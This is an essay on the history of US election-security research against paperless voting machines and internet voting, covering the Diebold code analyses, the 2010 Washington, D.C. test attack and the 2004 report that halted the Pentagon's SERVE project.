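# How Security Researchers Turned Their Case Against Internet Voting into Policy

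## Why voting moved to computers, and why the secret ballot makes that hard

Internet voting means returning a marked ballot electronically, by email, fax, web portal or phone app. US agencies usually call it "electronic ballot return". A paperless voting machine, technically a "direct recording electronic" machine or DRE, is a computer in a polling place that records votes only in its own memory. It belongs to the election office and may never connect to a network, whereas internet voting usually runs on the voter's own laptop or phone.

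American computer scientists have argued against both paperless voting machines and internet voting, and outsiders easily confuse the two disputes because they involve many of the same people. David Jefferson, then at the computer maker Compaq, led the technical side of California's study of internet voting in 2000. That October he also helped to run a federally funded workshop on the subject. The Internet Policy Institute's *Report of the National Workshop on Internet Voting* (2001) presents the organisers' conclusions. The panelists included Ronald Rivest of MIT, Barbara Simons of the Association for Computing Machinery and Avi Rubin of AT&T Research Labs, who in 2003 co-wrote a critique of a paperless machine's software. The two disputes also share a central complaint, which is that a program comes between the voter's choice and the count, and neither the voter nor an observer can see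 whether someone has altered it.

Computers came into American elections in stages. For much of the nineteenth century, parties printed their own ballots and voters cast them in public, which made votes easy to buy. After scandals in the 1880s, states adopted the "Australian" ballot, an official form that lists every candidate and that the voter marks alone. Lever machines, introduced in 1892, replaced paper with mechanical counters. Counties with long ballots later tired of moving the heavy machines and switched to punch cards, which computers could count quickly from 1964 on. Direct-recording electronic (DRE) machines arrived in the 1970s and optical scanners in the 1980s.

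The Congressional Research Service's *Election Reform and Electronic Voting Systems (DREs)*, published in November 2003, covers most of this history and highlights the records each system leaves. Officials can recount punch cards and scanned ballots by hand or on another machine, but a lever machine leaves them only its totals. A DRE can print its stored ballots for a recount, but as the Internet Policy Institute pointed out, the printout will repeat any error already in the memory.

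### What the secret ballot asks of a computer

The workshop panelists listed twelve qualities an election system should have, from accuracy to affordability. Three of them cause most of the difficulty. Only eligible people may vote, and only once. It must be impossible to link a vote to a voter. And the losers must be able to check the count, or they have little reason to accept it.

Secrecy and verifiability are in tension. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), a tutorial for newcomers, shows this with two extremes. If every voter signed the ballot, anyone could confirm that the right people had voted, but the votes would no longer be secret. If votes went into a sealed box that put out only the winner's name, secrecy would be perfect, but nobody could check the result.

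The secret ballot is also stricter than ordinary privacy, such as that of a medical file, which a patient may show to anyone. A voter must not be able to prove how she voted even if she wants to, because she could then sell her vote, and an employer or a husband could demand to see the proof. Specialists call a voting system that gives voters no such proof "receipt-free".

Yet the election office has to know who the voter is, or it could not turn away strangers and double voters. Paper absentee voting protects secrecy through the order of its steps, which Jefferson's committee described in the California Internet Voting Task Force's *Technical Committee Recommendations* (2000). The voter seals her ballot in an envelope and signs the outside. Clerks compare the signature with the one on file, check that she has not already voted, and record that she now has. Then they take out the ballot,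 add it to a pile of others, and keep the envelope. After that, nobody can match the ballot to her. The committee wanted software to handle electronic ballots the same way, by verifying the voter and then permanently separating her name from her vote.

That separation is why an election office cannot detect and correct fraud the way a bank can. Suppose a malicious program on a customer's laptop sends her $800 rent payment to a thief while the screen shows her landlord's name. When the landlord complains, she checks her statement, finds the wrong payee and calls the bank, which has a record of the sender, the recipient and the amount. The bank can reverse the payment or, failing that, absorb the loss. Now suppose the program changes her vote from Smith to Jones while the screen shows Smith. The office receives a ballot with valid credentials, removes her name and counts it for Jones. No one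 is missing a payment, and she gets no statement that would reveal the change. Even if she suspected it, officials could not find her ballot to correct it. A statement of how she voted would let her detect the change, but she could also show it to a vote buyer as proof.

David Dill, the Stanford computer scientist who founded the election-security group Verified Voting, used the missing statement to explain the problem to LAist. Jefferson (2014), a later chairman of the group, made the same comparison in *If I Can Shop and Bank Online, Why Can't I Vote Online?* He stressed that online merchants tolerate and manage small losses, whereas "silent, remote, automated manipulation" of an election could put the wrong person in office and leave no evidence for officials to find.

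Mailed ballots already have some of these faults. A relative can watch a voter fill one in, and the voter never learns whether the clerk read it correctly. The California committee accepted that the paper system allowed small-scale fraud, but argued that forging many paper registrations is tedious, risky work that leaves physical evidence, whereas one person could automate electronic fraud from anywhere in the world. The workshop's organisers also based their judgement on large-scale automated attacks. This argument about scale seems the strongest, since it does not depend on mailed ballots being safe.

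### Who decides, and who pays

In the United States, counties (or towns, in some states) buy their own voting equipment, choosing from systems that state officials have tested and certified. Federal standards have existed since 1990 but were voluntary, and 32 states had adopted them by the time of the workshop report. The standards specified what a system should reliably do, but not how it should do it.

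Counties often bought voting equipment from the lowest bidder and kept it for decades; some lever machines from the 1930s were still in service in 2000. This mix of systems also gives elections some protection, because someone who breaks into one county's system may find an entirely different one next door. Anyone who wants to stop the use of a type of voting system has to persuade a great many officials separately, unless Congress attaches conditions to funding.

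Congress did so after the presidential election of November 2000, when the result in Florida stayed in doubt for five weeks. The workshop had met less than a month before that election, and its participants had mostly assumed that existing systems were accurate enough and that the interesting question was convenience. By the time the organisers wrote their report, everyone's main concern was accuracy. The organisers thought the main trouble in Florida was less the equipment than the lack of rules for deciding which badly marked ballots to count, together with a recount procedure that did not fit the deadlines.

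The Help America Vote Act of 2002 authorised $3.65 billion over four years to replace punch-card and lever machines and improve election administration in other ways, and much of the money went towards equipment. From 2006 the law also required voting systems to warn voters who had marked too many candidates, and every polling place in a federal election to have at least one machine fully accessible to people with disabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, direct-recording electronic machines (DREs) were then the only ones that could meet the accessibility rule, so the law strongly favoured them. The accessibility argument was a good one and gave critics of DREs trouble for years, because a blind voter could use a touchscreen with audio unaided, which no paper ballot of the time allowed.

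The act did require a permanent paper record for recounts, but only for the system as a whole, not for each ballot, so a printed tally from a DRE was enough to comply. Voters never saw that tally, and it could not show whether the machine had stored their choices correctly. The campaign for a paper record that voters can check, and for audits that use it, began in response to this gap.

Defenders of the machines replied, according to the Congressional Research Service, that nobody had demonstrated a case of computer tampering in a public election. This is some evidence that the machines were secure, but weaker than it would be in banking. If the critics were right that tampering could leave no trace, one would expect a clean record whether or not tampering had occurred.

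### The first internet votes and the first warnings

Internet voting had by then been developing separately for a few years. Its supporters expected it to raise turnout, especially among the young, and to help travellers, people who could not leave home and Americans abroad. Some thought it inevitable. The evidence that it would raise turnout was thin. Arizona's Democrats let people vote online in their presidential primary in March 2000, and participation rose over 1996, but President Clinton had been unopposed that year, and even in 2000 fewer than a tenth of registered Democrats took part. Social scientists at the workshop noted that earlier reforms to make voting easier, such as voting by mail, had done little for turnout.

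California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, had already asked more than two dozen volunteers, including election officials, academics, and employees of voting companies, to study internet voting. The California Internet Voting Task Force's *A Report on the Feasibility of Internet Voting* (2000) was more favorable to the idea than its later reputation suggests. The press seems to have read it as a rejection, judging by Nextgov's *Task force casts vote against online elections* (2000). Fifteen years later, von Spakovsky's *The Dangers of Internet Voting* (2015), a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted the task force on viruses but left out its view that an internet ballot could be made at least as secure against tampering as California's absentee ballot.

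The task force proposed introducing internet voting in four stages. Voters would start on internet-connected machines in their own polling place, then use them at any polling place in the county, then at county-run kiosks without poll workers, and finally vote from their own computers. The internet would supplement paper throughout, not replace it.

The obstacle to the last stage was malicious software. A county can strip its own machines down to the minimum needed for voting, but it cannot do that to a home computer. The task force suggested sending each voter a clean, single-use operating system and browser, but admitted that voters might find the precautions more trouble than going to the polls. Jefferson's technical committee was firmer than the main report and recommended against voting from home or office computers until someone offered a satisfactory solution. It was less worried about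 DREs, which it thought did not raise the more serious problems of internet voting. In January 2000, the main question for these experts was whether officials controlled the computer, not yet whether a paper record existed.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was building the kind of system the committee advised against. The Uniformed and Overseas Citizens Absentee Voting Act (UOCAVA) protects the voting rights of service members, their families and citizens abroad. The Federal Voting Assistance Program, the defense office that administers the act, had repeatedly found in surveys that slow mail kept these people from voting. So in the November 2000 election, it let volunteers cast binding votes from their own computers. The program's *Voting Over the Internet Pilot Project Assessment Report* (2001) describes the project.

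Each volunteer received a CD-ROM with software that worked only in the Netscape browser on Windows 95 or 98. Volunteers also received a digital certificate, an electronic credential used to identify the voter and sign the ballot. The software encrypted the marked ballot and sent it to the voter's local election office through a Pentagon server, which could read the address but not the vote. Two officials at the office, acting together, removed the voter's identity, decrypted the ballot and printed it. Staff then copied the choices by hand onto ordinary absentee ballots, because the system was not connected to the counting machines.

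Officials expected nearly 500 participants, according to GCN's *Defense doesn't learn much from its e-voting pilot* (2001). They got 84 voters, spread over 21 states and 11 countries. The pilot cost $6.2 million, or $73,809 a vote by the Center for Public Integrity's calculation. The Pentagon office fairly objected that a research prototype costs more than a system in regular use.

The office judged that it had kept the risks under control "within a small-scale, tightly controlled demonstration". The participating states had capped each jurisdiction at 50 voters so that the trial could not affect any race, which also meant that nobody had much reason to attack it. When a local server failed, staff could phone or email the voter and ask for the ballot again. The trial showed that the procedure worked but revealed little about how the system would withstand an attack, and the office expected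 a larger version to attract people with malicious intent.

It therefore declined to recommend internet voting as the next step. It considered kiosks, which would have avoided using voters' own computers, but serving voters all over the world would have taken thousands of kiosks. It proposed online registration instead, along with more research on internet voting. But Congress ordered a larger trial in the defense act for fiscal 2002. The Pentagon called off that trial in early 2004, as Garamone (2004) reported for the military's news service in *Defense Department axing Internet voting plans*.

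The workshop report came out in March 2001, three months before the Pentagon's assessment. President Clinton had asked for the study in December 1999, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. C.D. Mote, the University of Maryland president who chaired it, wrote in the preface that "it's a lot harder than it looks at first". He and his colleagues distinguished between voting at polling places, at kiosks and from "remote" computers, which is what most people now mean by internet voting. They thought that polling-place systems could be used responsibly within several election cycles. They concluded that remote systems should stay out of public elections until researchers had dealt with substantial technical and social problems.

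Encryption does not help much with the worst of these. It protects the ballot between the voter's computer and the server, but a hostile program in the operating system or browser can change the choice before encryption begins. Antivirus software mostly looks for known malicious programs, so a new one written for a single election could go undetected. Attackers could also lure voters to a fake site, or flood the real one with traffic until nobody could reach it. A polling-place machine can store its votes during such a flood and send them later, but a home computer cannot safely do the same because a stored ballot would show how its owner had voted.

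The organisers made one exception in a footnote, saying that remote voting might suit special populations in the near term, such as service members and government employees overseas, if officials weighed each case separately. The organisers did not explain how these voters' computers would be any safer than other people's. Elsewhere in the report, the reasoning is that few people would vote this way, so they could benefit greatly with little risk to the whole election.

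American internet voting in late 2026 is still more or less limited to that exception. The general public votes on paper or on machines in polling places, and the states that accept ballots electronically do so chiefly for military and overseas voters. Equipment that leaves a paper record has replaced most paperless machines. The Pentagon has no successor to its trial under way. Congress dropped the requirement for one in the defense act for fiscal 2015, and the department then stopped exploring the idea, according to the Federal Voting Assistance Program's *FVAP Releases Research Related to Electronic Voting Demonstration Project* (2015). Researchers are still trying to combine secrecy with a checkable count. Keeler and Smyth, writing in February 2026, argue that modern cryptography can deliver both, but they also say that researchers routinely break the electronic systems already emerging,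 and that a sound scheme does not guarantee a sound voting system.

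## Getting to examine the real systems

Before 2003, computer scientists who distrusted paperless voting machines argued mostly from general knowledge of software. Most manufacturers treated their code as a trade secret, and the Congressional Research Service noted that this left outside experts unable to judge how easily someone could tamper with it. Election officials relied on certification by laboratories, which an association of state election directors chose to test each system against the federal standards. The laboratories kept a copy of the approved software in case anyone later questioned what had run on election day, but they did not publish their analyses. If a critic called the machines insecure, the vendor could answer that the critic had never examined one.

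Over the next seven years, researchers examined real voting systems by reading leaked code, getting a machine from a private owner, and accepting a city's invitation to attack its system.

### Leaked code

Bev Harris, who wrote a book on electronic voting, announced that the source code of the AccuVote-TS, a touchscreen machine made by Diebold, had turned up on the internet. Diebold was the fastest-growing vendor of electronic voting machines, with systems in 37 states. In July 2003, Kohno, Stubblefield, Avi Rubin, by then at Johns Hopkins University, and Dan Wallach of Rice University published their study of the code, *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*.

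The code had about 49,600 lines, the newest from April 2002. The researchers compiled it on ordinary Windows computers, which confirmed that they had a complete program. Then they worked out what a voter, a poll worker, a Diebold programmer, or someone with access to the phone line could do to an election.

Poll workers gave each voter a smartcard, a plastic card with a chip, to start the machine. The code did so little to check these cards that a voter could make her own and vote repeatedly without leaving a trace. She could also end the election early. When a machine fetched its ballot or sent in results, neither end of the connection verified the other, so someone with access to the connection could alter the data. Where Diebold had used encryption, it had used it incorrectly. The researchers also found no sign that anyone controlled changes to the code, which would have made it easy for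 a dishonest programmer to insert malicious code unnoticed. They judged the system "far below even the most minimal security standards" and recommended a paper record that voters could check.

The researchers had no code for the server that collected results from the machines, and they had to guess how election offices used the equipment, though they stated their assumptions.

Diebold attacked these gaps within two days. In its *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003), the company complained that the researchers had run an old version of the software on a device it was never meant for. It said the real terminals had no permanent internet connection, keyboard or disk drive, and that results sent by modem were unofficial, so officials would notice any change when they compared them with the memory cards. More generally, it argued that it was wrong to demand that each part of a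 system resist every attack when locks, tests and observers protected the whole.

The point about unofficial results was fair, and the general argument is reasonable too, since a software flaw matters less when other safeguards are in place. But the argument holds only if those safeguards work, and researchers cannot tell from source code whether they do.

Maryland planned to buy $55.6 million worth of Diebold equipment, as The Washington Times (2003) reported that August, and Governor Robert Ehrlich ordered a review from SAIC, a government contractor. SAIC's staff spent three weeks interviewing officials, visiting sites, and examining the hardware and software. SAIC's *Risk Assessment Report Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting System and Processes* (2003) said that Rubin did not fully understand Maryland's procedures, which reduced or eliminated many of the vulnerabilities he had described. But SAIC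 made many of the same observations about the code as the academics had. It also identified problems that nobody could have found by reading the code. For example, Maryland relied on Diebold to load the certified version of the software and had connected its elections server to an internal network. SAIC concluded that the system as a whole was "at high risk of compromise".

Ehrlich approved the statewide installation anyway. His press release, reprinted in Scoop's *Maryland Proceeds with Voting Machine Installation* (2003), called the review "positive". The Maryland State Board of Elections says in *Voting System Security* that the state carried out all the remedies the review listed. But few people could check the governor's description of the review, because Maryland released only a heavily redacted copy. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, complained about the redactions in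 *Diebold Voting Machines "At High Risk of Compromise"*, published by the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. The piece also cited a *Washington Post* report that SAIC had found 328 weaknesses, 26 of them critical.

In January 2004, another contractor, RABA, conducted a second review for Maryland by attacking the machines in a mock election, with the system set up as the state planned to use it in its March primary. RABA's team voted more than once with altered smartcards, which Diebold had said would be difficult, and rearranged ballots so that voters chose the wrong candidates. RABA's *Trusted Agent Report Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting System* concluded that the state's election system contained "considerable security risks". These results made it hard to argue that the academics' main findings came from running old code on the wrong computer.

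Rubin also lost some credibility over the study. In August 2003 he disclosed that he had held a financial interest in VoteHere, a Diebold competitor, and served on its advisory board while he worked on the study. Diebold expressed "shock and disappointment", according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Diebold fires back on 'bias' of e-voting critic* (2003). The later reviews suggest that the interest did not distort the analysis, but they were not available in August, when Diebold was trying to persuade officials to distrust the study. Rubin could have avoided the problem by disclosing the tie at the start.

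Even so, the study changed the debate. By November 2003 the Congressional Research Service saw an emerging consensus that paperless machines in general fell short of accepted security principles. The study had less effect on purchases, and in 2006 every county in Maryland was still using the AccuVote-TS.

### A machine in hand

Harri Hursti, a security researcher, examined the hardware and installed software of Diebold's machines and reported in 2006 that anyone with a few minutes' physical access could replace the programs that ran them. None of the published studies, including the two Maryland had paid for, had found this flaw.

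That September, Feldman, Halderman and Felten (2006) demonstrated the danger in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuVote-TS Voting Machine*, using a machine they had obtained from "a private party". In their Princeton laboratory, they wrote software that moved votes from one candidate to another and altered every log and counter to match, so that even a careful examination of the machine's records would find nothing wrong. Installing it took as little as a minute. They also wrote a version that spread between machines on the memory cards that election workers use to load ballots and collect results.

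Having a machine let the researchers test the physical safeguards that Diebold had cited in 2003. A small locked door covered the memory card. One member of the team could pick the lock in under ten seconds, and online shops sold the same key for office furniture and hotel minibars. In some places poll workers took the machines home the night before an election.

Diebold's reply repeated much of what it had said in 2003, and the Princeton team answered it line by line in *Refuting Diebold's Response*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Diebold said the researchers had ignored security tape and numbered seals, but their paper discussed both and explained why they would not stop the attacks. Diebold also objected that the team had introduced a virus to a machine that is never on a network, but the virus spread on memory cards and did not need a network. The company listed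 newer security features without claiming that any of them would have prevented the attacks.

Diebold's best objection was that the software was two generations old. The Princeton machine ran a version from 2002, and the study could not prove that the current one had the same faults. The researchers answered that the 2002 version had passed certification and served in national elections, and that Diebold had made the same assurances about it at the time. They also pointed out that the vendors paid the "independent" laboratories that tested it and received their reports. This history was a good reason to distrust the new assurances, though it was not evidence about the new software. Anyone who studies second-hand equipment will run into this problem, because the vendor decides who may see the latest version. The team could only ask Diebold to let outsiders evaluate it, but a state can require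 this, as California did in 2007.

The study also examined only one product, which Feldman and colleagues chose because they had access to it. They expected similar studies of rival machines to raise similar concerns. But they thought someone could build a suitably secure voting machine at reasonable cost if it came with a paper record that voters could check, random audits and truly independent review.

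### An invited attack in Washington, D.C.

Internet voting systems are harder to examine this way. A private owner can give researchers a polling-place machine, but the central part of an internet voting system runs on servers that belong to the election office or its contractor. Outsiders who break into those servers without permission risk prosecution. Washington, D.C. gave outsiders that permission in 2010.

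The District had about 1,000 registered military and overseas voters, and slow mail put many of their ballots at risk. They could already return ballots by email or fax, which the elections board considered insecure and bad for secrecy. The board used federal money to build a website with the Open Source Digital Voting Foundation, a nonprofit. A voter would log in with a PIN sent by mail, download a ballot, mark it on the computer and upload it. The server would encrypt the ballot, and after the election officials would decrypt it on a computer with no internet connection, print it, and count it with the mailed ballots.

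The board planned to use the system in the November election, but first it published the source code and a network diagram and invited the public to attack a trial version. According to the D.C. Board of Elections and Ethics' *Making Reform a Reality* (2011), the board wanted to learn whether the technology could withstand an attack and whether its staff could respond to one. Some experts opposed even the trial. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist, lists their warnings in a timeline reproduced in The Brad Blog's *Hackers Inject Univ. of Michigan 'Fight Song' Onto System* (2010). On September 24, thirteen computer scientists and lawyers wrote to the council member who oversaw elections about problems with the test, and two advocacy groups told her that the system seemed to violate the District's law on verifiable ballots.

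The test opened on Tuesday, September 28, with three days' notice. J. Alex Halderman, one of the Princeton authors and by then a professor at the University of Michigan, had put together a small team. *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System* (Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues, 2012) describes how, after a few hours with the published code, the team found a mistake in a single line of the program that handled uploaded ballots. By Wednesday afternoon the team was using that mistake to control the server.

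The team replaced every ballot already cast with one of its own and set the server to do the same to new ones. The replacement votes were mostly for "evil science fiction robots", as Halderman later told the D.C. Council. The team could also see how nearly every voter had voted. To leave a sign of its intrusion, it made the page that thanked voters play the Michigan fight song after a few seconds.

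The team did not tell the board about the intrusion because it wanted to give the administrators a chance to detect it and recover, as they would have to in a real election. The administrators did not notice it. By Thursday morning, testers were hearing the music. One person asked on a mailing list that officials followed, "does anyone know what tune they play for successful voters?", and another reader recognised the song. The board shut the server down on Friday afternoon, October 1, about 36 hours after the attack was finished by the team's count, citing "usability issues".

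The board had installed a device to detect intruders, but had placed it where it could not read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack. Officials took several days to work out what had changed by comparing the server with an earlier copy. They learned only after the trial that the team had also watched the server room through unprotected webcams and entered nearby network equipment, partly by using an unchanged factory password. This equipment was not part of the trial, but the District planned to use it in the network that would carry real votes. While the team had access to the equipment, it blocked people in Iran, China and elsewhere who were trying to guess the passwords. The team took these attempts for the routine attacks that any computer on the internet attracts.

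The server also held a 937-page file of the letters to real voters, including their PINs for the real election. The PINs became useless once the board cancelled electronic return, as it later said. But the board had scheduled the test to end only three days before real voting began, and the letters had already gone out. If testers had found nothing, anyone who had quietly copied the file could have voted in those people's names.

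On Tuesday, October 5, the board reopened the site with the upload function disabled. That November, about 40 of the roughly 900 invited voters used it to get a blank ballot, which they could return by mail, email or fax. The District had never put email or fax return through a public test like the one the upload function failed. Susannah Goodman of the advocacy group Common Cause had raised this at the council hearing on October 8, according to the transcript in The Brad Blog's *J. Alex Halderman Testimony to D.C. City Council on Internet Voting Hack* (2010). She said that faxes often travel over the internet too, and that nobody would know how vulnerable the email servers were until officials opened them to a similar test.

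The board blamed the failure on an untested software component, the release of the source code, and the testers' "motivation to undermine the concept of online ballot transmission". Wolchok and colleagues replied that the fault appeared to lie in the developers' own code and that the component's makers had fixed a similar mistake months earlier. They said that having the source code had saved time, but that a determined attacker could get it by bribing an insider or breaking into a developer's computer. Diebold's leak supports their argument, and Switzerland has since chosen to publish the code of its own internet voting system. The board had a better case when it complained that reporters described the hack of an election system, since the team had broken into a site built for testing.

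Even a clean result would have shown little about the system's security. Halderman told the council that testers may have less money and motivation than real attackers, or just less luck. In D.C., the server's logs showed only a handful of attempts besides the Michigan team's, all of them simple. If the Michigan team had not taken part, the system might well have passed.

Agreeing to a public test is also politically risky. Gregory Miller of the Open Source Digital Voting Foundation wrote in a comment on The Brad Blog that the test had succeeded because it exposed the problem before anyone cast a real vote. But he added that the foundation would never have taken part if it had foreseen the backlash. This worried some of the critics as well. Halderman and Goodman both praised the board in front of the council for allowing the test, which was probably wise as well as polite, since they wanted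 other election offices to do the same.

### Legal risk

In the autumn of 2003, Diebold used copyright law against some of its critics, objecting when people reposted its internal documents online. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, defended the news site IndyMedia in a letter that October (EFF 2003). The group argued that the reposting was fair use because the documents informed a debate about elections and did not compete with anything Diebold sold.

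The Digital Millennium Copyright Act posed a broader threat to security research. It forbids people to bypass the technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software. A researcher who defeated a voting machine's protections to read its program could therefore break the law even when no election was involved. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, and did so for good-faith security research in October 2015, nine years after the Princeton study, in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2015). Researchers had to wait a year to use the exemption on most products, but they could use it on voting machines immediately, according to IP Intelligence Report's *The Give and Take of the 2015 Library of Congress Sec. 1201* (2015).

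The exemption required researchers to work in a controlled environment and break no other law, including the federal law against computer hacking. *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, from TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that these conditions still deterred legitimate work. It listed voting machines among the systems that researchers could not safely study, although the rule covered them. On a plain reading, the exemption protects someone who buys a used machine and opens it in a laboratory, but it does little for someone who wants to probe a working internet voting server, because that still requires the owner's permission.

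Permission to examine a system can come with conditions or leave legal doubts. A vendor or agency may want a secrecy agreement, which can stop a researcher from publishing. The outside experts who reviewed the Pentagon's internet voting project refused to sign one. In D.C., Wolchok and colleagues suspected that few people took part in the test partly because testers' legal protection was uncertain.

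### Whom to tell first

A researcher who finds a flaw must choose between publishing at once and warning the vendor first. People usually argue for a private warning because it gives the company time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it. This argument depends on the company being willing and able to do so quickly. The flaw Hursti found could not be repaired in the usual way, because malicious software already on a machine could falsely report that it had installed an update. Feldman and colleagues thought some of the problems would require new hardware. Diebold had responded to each outside study with a denial.

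Officials also needed to know in time to protect the coming election. Rubin and Felten advised them to lock the machines away under close watch and, where possible, prepare paper ballots as a backup. But Hursti's report came out in the middle of the primary season, when full instructions could have helped an attacker, so he and his publisher, Black Box Voting, announced the flaw and its consequences while withholding some of the details. Researchers who took apart the phone-voting app Voatz in 2020 had to weigh the same considerations.

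The compromise seems right to me as a general rule for this kind of equipment, though it asks readers to take something on trust.

Rubin and Felten knew most of the missing details, but they could only call the findings plausible because they had no machine to repeat the work on. The Princeton demonstration settled the matter later that year.

Maryland withheld far more. According to Rubin and Felten, it blacked out two-thirds of the SAIC report, so when the flaw Hursti found became public, nobody outside SAIC and the state government could tell whether Maryland had known about it since 2003.

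The Michigan team had an easier choice because its target held no real votes. It published a general account four days after the shutdown and the technical paper in 2012. In *Hacking the D.C. Internet Voting Pilot*, published by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Halderman wrote that the specific mistake was simple to fix, but he was confident that his team would have found another way in without it. Whenever researchers publish, a vendor can correct the fault they report and then declare the system safe, much as Diebold pointed to its newer software in 2006.

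## The 2004 report that stopped the Pentagon's internet voting project

The Pentagon planned to use an internet voting system in the 2004 presidential election. In January of that year, four computer scientists argued that no correction would make the system secure enough, so its vendor could not answer them by fixing individual faults. Ten days later, the deputy defense secretary decided not to use it.

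### What the Pentagon was building

The system was the larger trial that Congress had ordered after the 84-voter pilot of 2000. The law called for a demonstration in the 2002 general election but passed only in December 2001, so the Pentagon used a provision that let it wait until 2004. Officials named it the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment, or SERVE, and hired the technology company Accenture to build it. Schwartz's *New York Times* story, *Report Says Internet Voting System Is Too Insecure to Use*, put the cost at $22 million.

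By January 2004, 50 counties had joined, in Arkansas, Florida, Hawaii, North Carolina, South Carolina, Utah and Washington. According to the Department of Defense's *Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment*, an account of the project marked for internal use only, officials wanted 100,000 volunteers, about 1.5 percent of the six million people they thought eligible. They thought a smaller group might not show whether internet voting increased turnout among those eligible. SERVE could not work under the 50-voter cap that had kept the pilot from affecting any race.

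A voter needed a digital credential. Military staff could get one with their identity card, and civilians had to show identification in person to an approved "trusted agent". The voter could then register and vote from any Windows computer with a suitable browser, which downloaded a small program from SERVE. After she marked her ballot, the central server sent back a summary of her choices to check and sign electronically. The server then separated her name from the ballot and encrypted the ballot again so that only her county could read it. A county official downloaded the ballots to a special laptop, which decrypted and counted them. Unlike the pilot, SERVE did not copy the votes onto paper ballots.

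The software was nearly finished by the end of 2003. An independent laboratory still had to certify it, so SERVE missed South Carolina's presidential primary, according to Route Fifty's *Some security analysts cast a 'no' vote on Defense's online absentee voting*. About 400 people had asked to be notified when the system opened, though the main recruiting drive had not begun.

### The panel and the secrecy agreement

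The Pentagon's voting office had asked two groups to review SERVE's security. One, made up of government specialists, including some from the National Security Agency and the CIA, commented on the project's own threat analysis. The other, the Security Peer Review Group, consisted of outside experts brought in under a contract with the California Institute of Technology. The office chose people who disagreed about internet voting because it would have to report the results to Congress and wanted a balanced assessment. Thad Hall of the Century Foundation, who defended SERVE, told Route Fifty that the group included "people we knew were highly critical of Internet voting".

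Accounts differ on how many outside experts were in the group, but ten is the better-supported figure. The Department of Defense, which convened the group, gives that number, as do press reports of the time. The four critics wrote that they belonged to a group of eight, in a footnote to *Analyzing Internet voting security* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004), the journal version of their report. The footnote refers to "computer scientists and security experts", so it may leave out members from other fields, such as the political scientist Michael Alvarez.

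Defense officials asked the reviewers to sign an agreement not to discuss their opinions publicly. The group refused, and the department eventually let its members review SERVE anyway. Avi Rubin and Barbara Simons, two of the four reviewers, told the story in Government Executive's *Rock the Vote*.

This refusal mattered because the Pentagon planned to send its final report to Congress in June 2005, seven months after the election. If the reviewers had promised silence, the public might have learned of their objections only after SERVE had counted real votes. By refusing, they risked losing their access, and with it the authority that came from seeing the system from the inside. The department gave way, perhaps because a review without well-known sceptics would have convinced few people.

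Between the group's two meetings, the four decided to write a report on security alone. They gave a draft to *The New York Times*, and defense officials and Accenture pointed out passages they considered wrong. Meg McLaughlin, who ran Accenture's election business, later complained that the four corrected these passages only after journalists had the draft. Simons replied that only the *Times* had received the draft and that the corrected version was online before any story ran. Letting Accenture check the facts was sensible, but it would have been safer to do so before giving the draft to a newspaper, because the dispute gave the company something to discuss other than the findings.

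### Why fixing SERVE would not have been enough

The report came out on January 20. Its authors were David Jefferson (by then at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory), Rubin, Simons and David Wagner (University of California at Berkeley). *A Security Analysis of the Secure Electronic Registration and Voting Experiment (SERVE)* (Jefferson, Rubin and colleagues, 2004) began with critics' existing complaints about paperless voting machines, such as secret software and the lack of a record that voters could check, and applied them all to SERVE.

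They then turned to problems that polling-place machines do not have. SERVE relied on voters' own computers and the internet, neither of which the Pentagon controlled, so it was exposed to the malicious software, fake sites and floods of traffic that the 2000 workshop had warned about. The four had looked for a version of SERVE that would give up some convenience for better security, but every one they tried had the same kinds of weakness.

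Some of the faults they found were ordinary design mistakes. For instance, a county official could learn how each person had voted by downloading ballots so often that each batch held only one new vote and one new name. Accenture could have fixed that by releasing ballots only in large batches. But the authors did not base their recommendation on such faults, so Accenture could not answer it by fixing bugs.

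SERVE's own staff agreed with the critics about home computers. In its *Threat Risk Assessment* (2004), dated two months after the critics' report, the Federal Voting Assistance Program conceded that insecure browsers and operating systems would always let someone install malicious software on a voter's machine. The software could go undetected until election day and then change the vote without the voter's knowledge. McLaughlin also did not dispute that online voting could never be immune to attack.

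The builders had tried to make such a change visible. SERVE sent its summary of the voter's choices as a picture over a patterned background, which would be hard for a hostile program to imitate. The picture also contained a word that the voter had to type, to show that a person was looking at it. SERVE then sent her an email confirming that it had received a ballot, but the email didn't show how she had voted. Some counties would let her cancel that ballot and cast another. Jefferson and colleagues pointed out that the other checks worked only if voters knew exactly what the real process looked like. Few would have used SERVE before, so an attacker could show them a convincing imitation.

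The claim that no redesign would help is a little too strong. California's task force had proposed sending each voter a clean operating system, for instance on a disk, which would have kept most malicious software out of the voting session. It would have done nothing against a flood of traffic, though, and someone voting from an office or an internet café often could not restart the computer from a disk. The claim holds for any system that lets people vote from whatever computer they have, as SERVE was meant to do.

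### Large attacks that nobody notices

Every voting system has weaknesses, so the authors also had to show why these were worse than most. They argued that one person could attack many votes at once, from a country that American law could not reach. The journal version gives examples from the previous few years. In 2001 a malicious program called Code Red infected 360,000 computers in 14 hours. In February 2000 a teenager outside the United States flooded the websites of CNN, Yahoo and eBay with traffic. A similar attack disrupted an internet election in Canada in 2003.

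An attacker could also choose whose votes to affect. Someone who opposed a candidate could plant malicious code on that candidate's website that stopped visitors' computers from working with SERVE. Or he could set up a fake voting site between voters and the real one, see how each person voted, and pass on only the votes he liked. The other voters would see what looked like a normal session, but SERVE would never receive their ballots.

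The authors did not estimate the probability of these attacks and said that nobody could. They relied instead on how easy the attacks were and how tempting a target an American presidential election would be. Their argument does not show that an attack on SERVE was likely, but it does shift the burden of proof, because officials who could not estimate the risk either were proposing to accept it on behalf of everyone who voted in those states.

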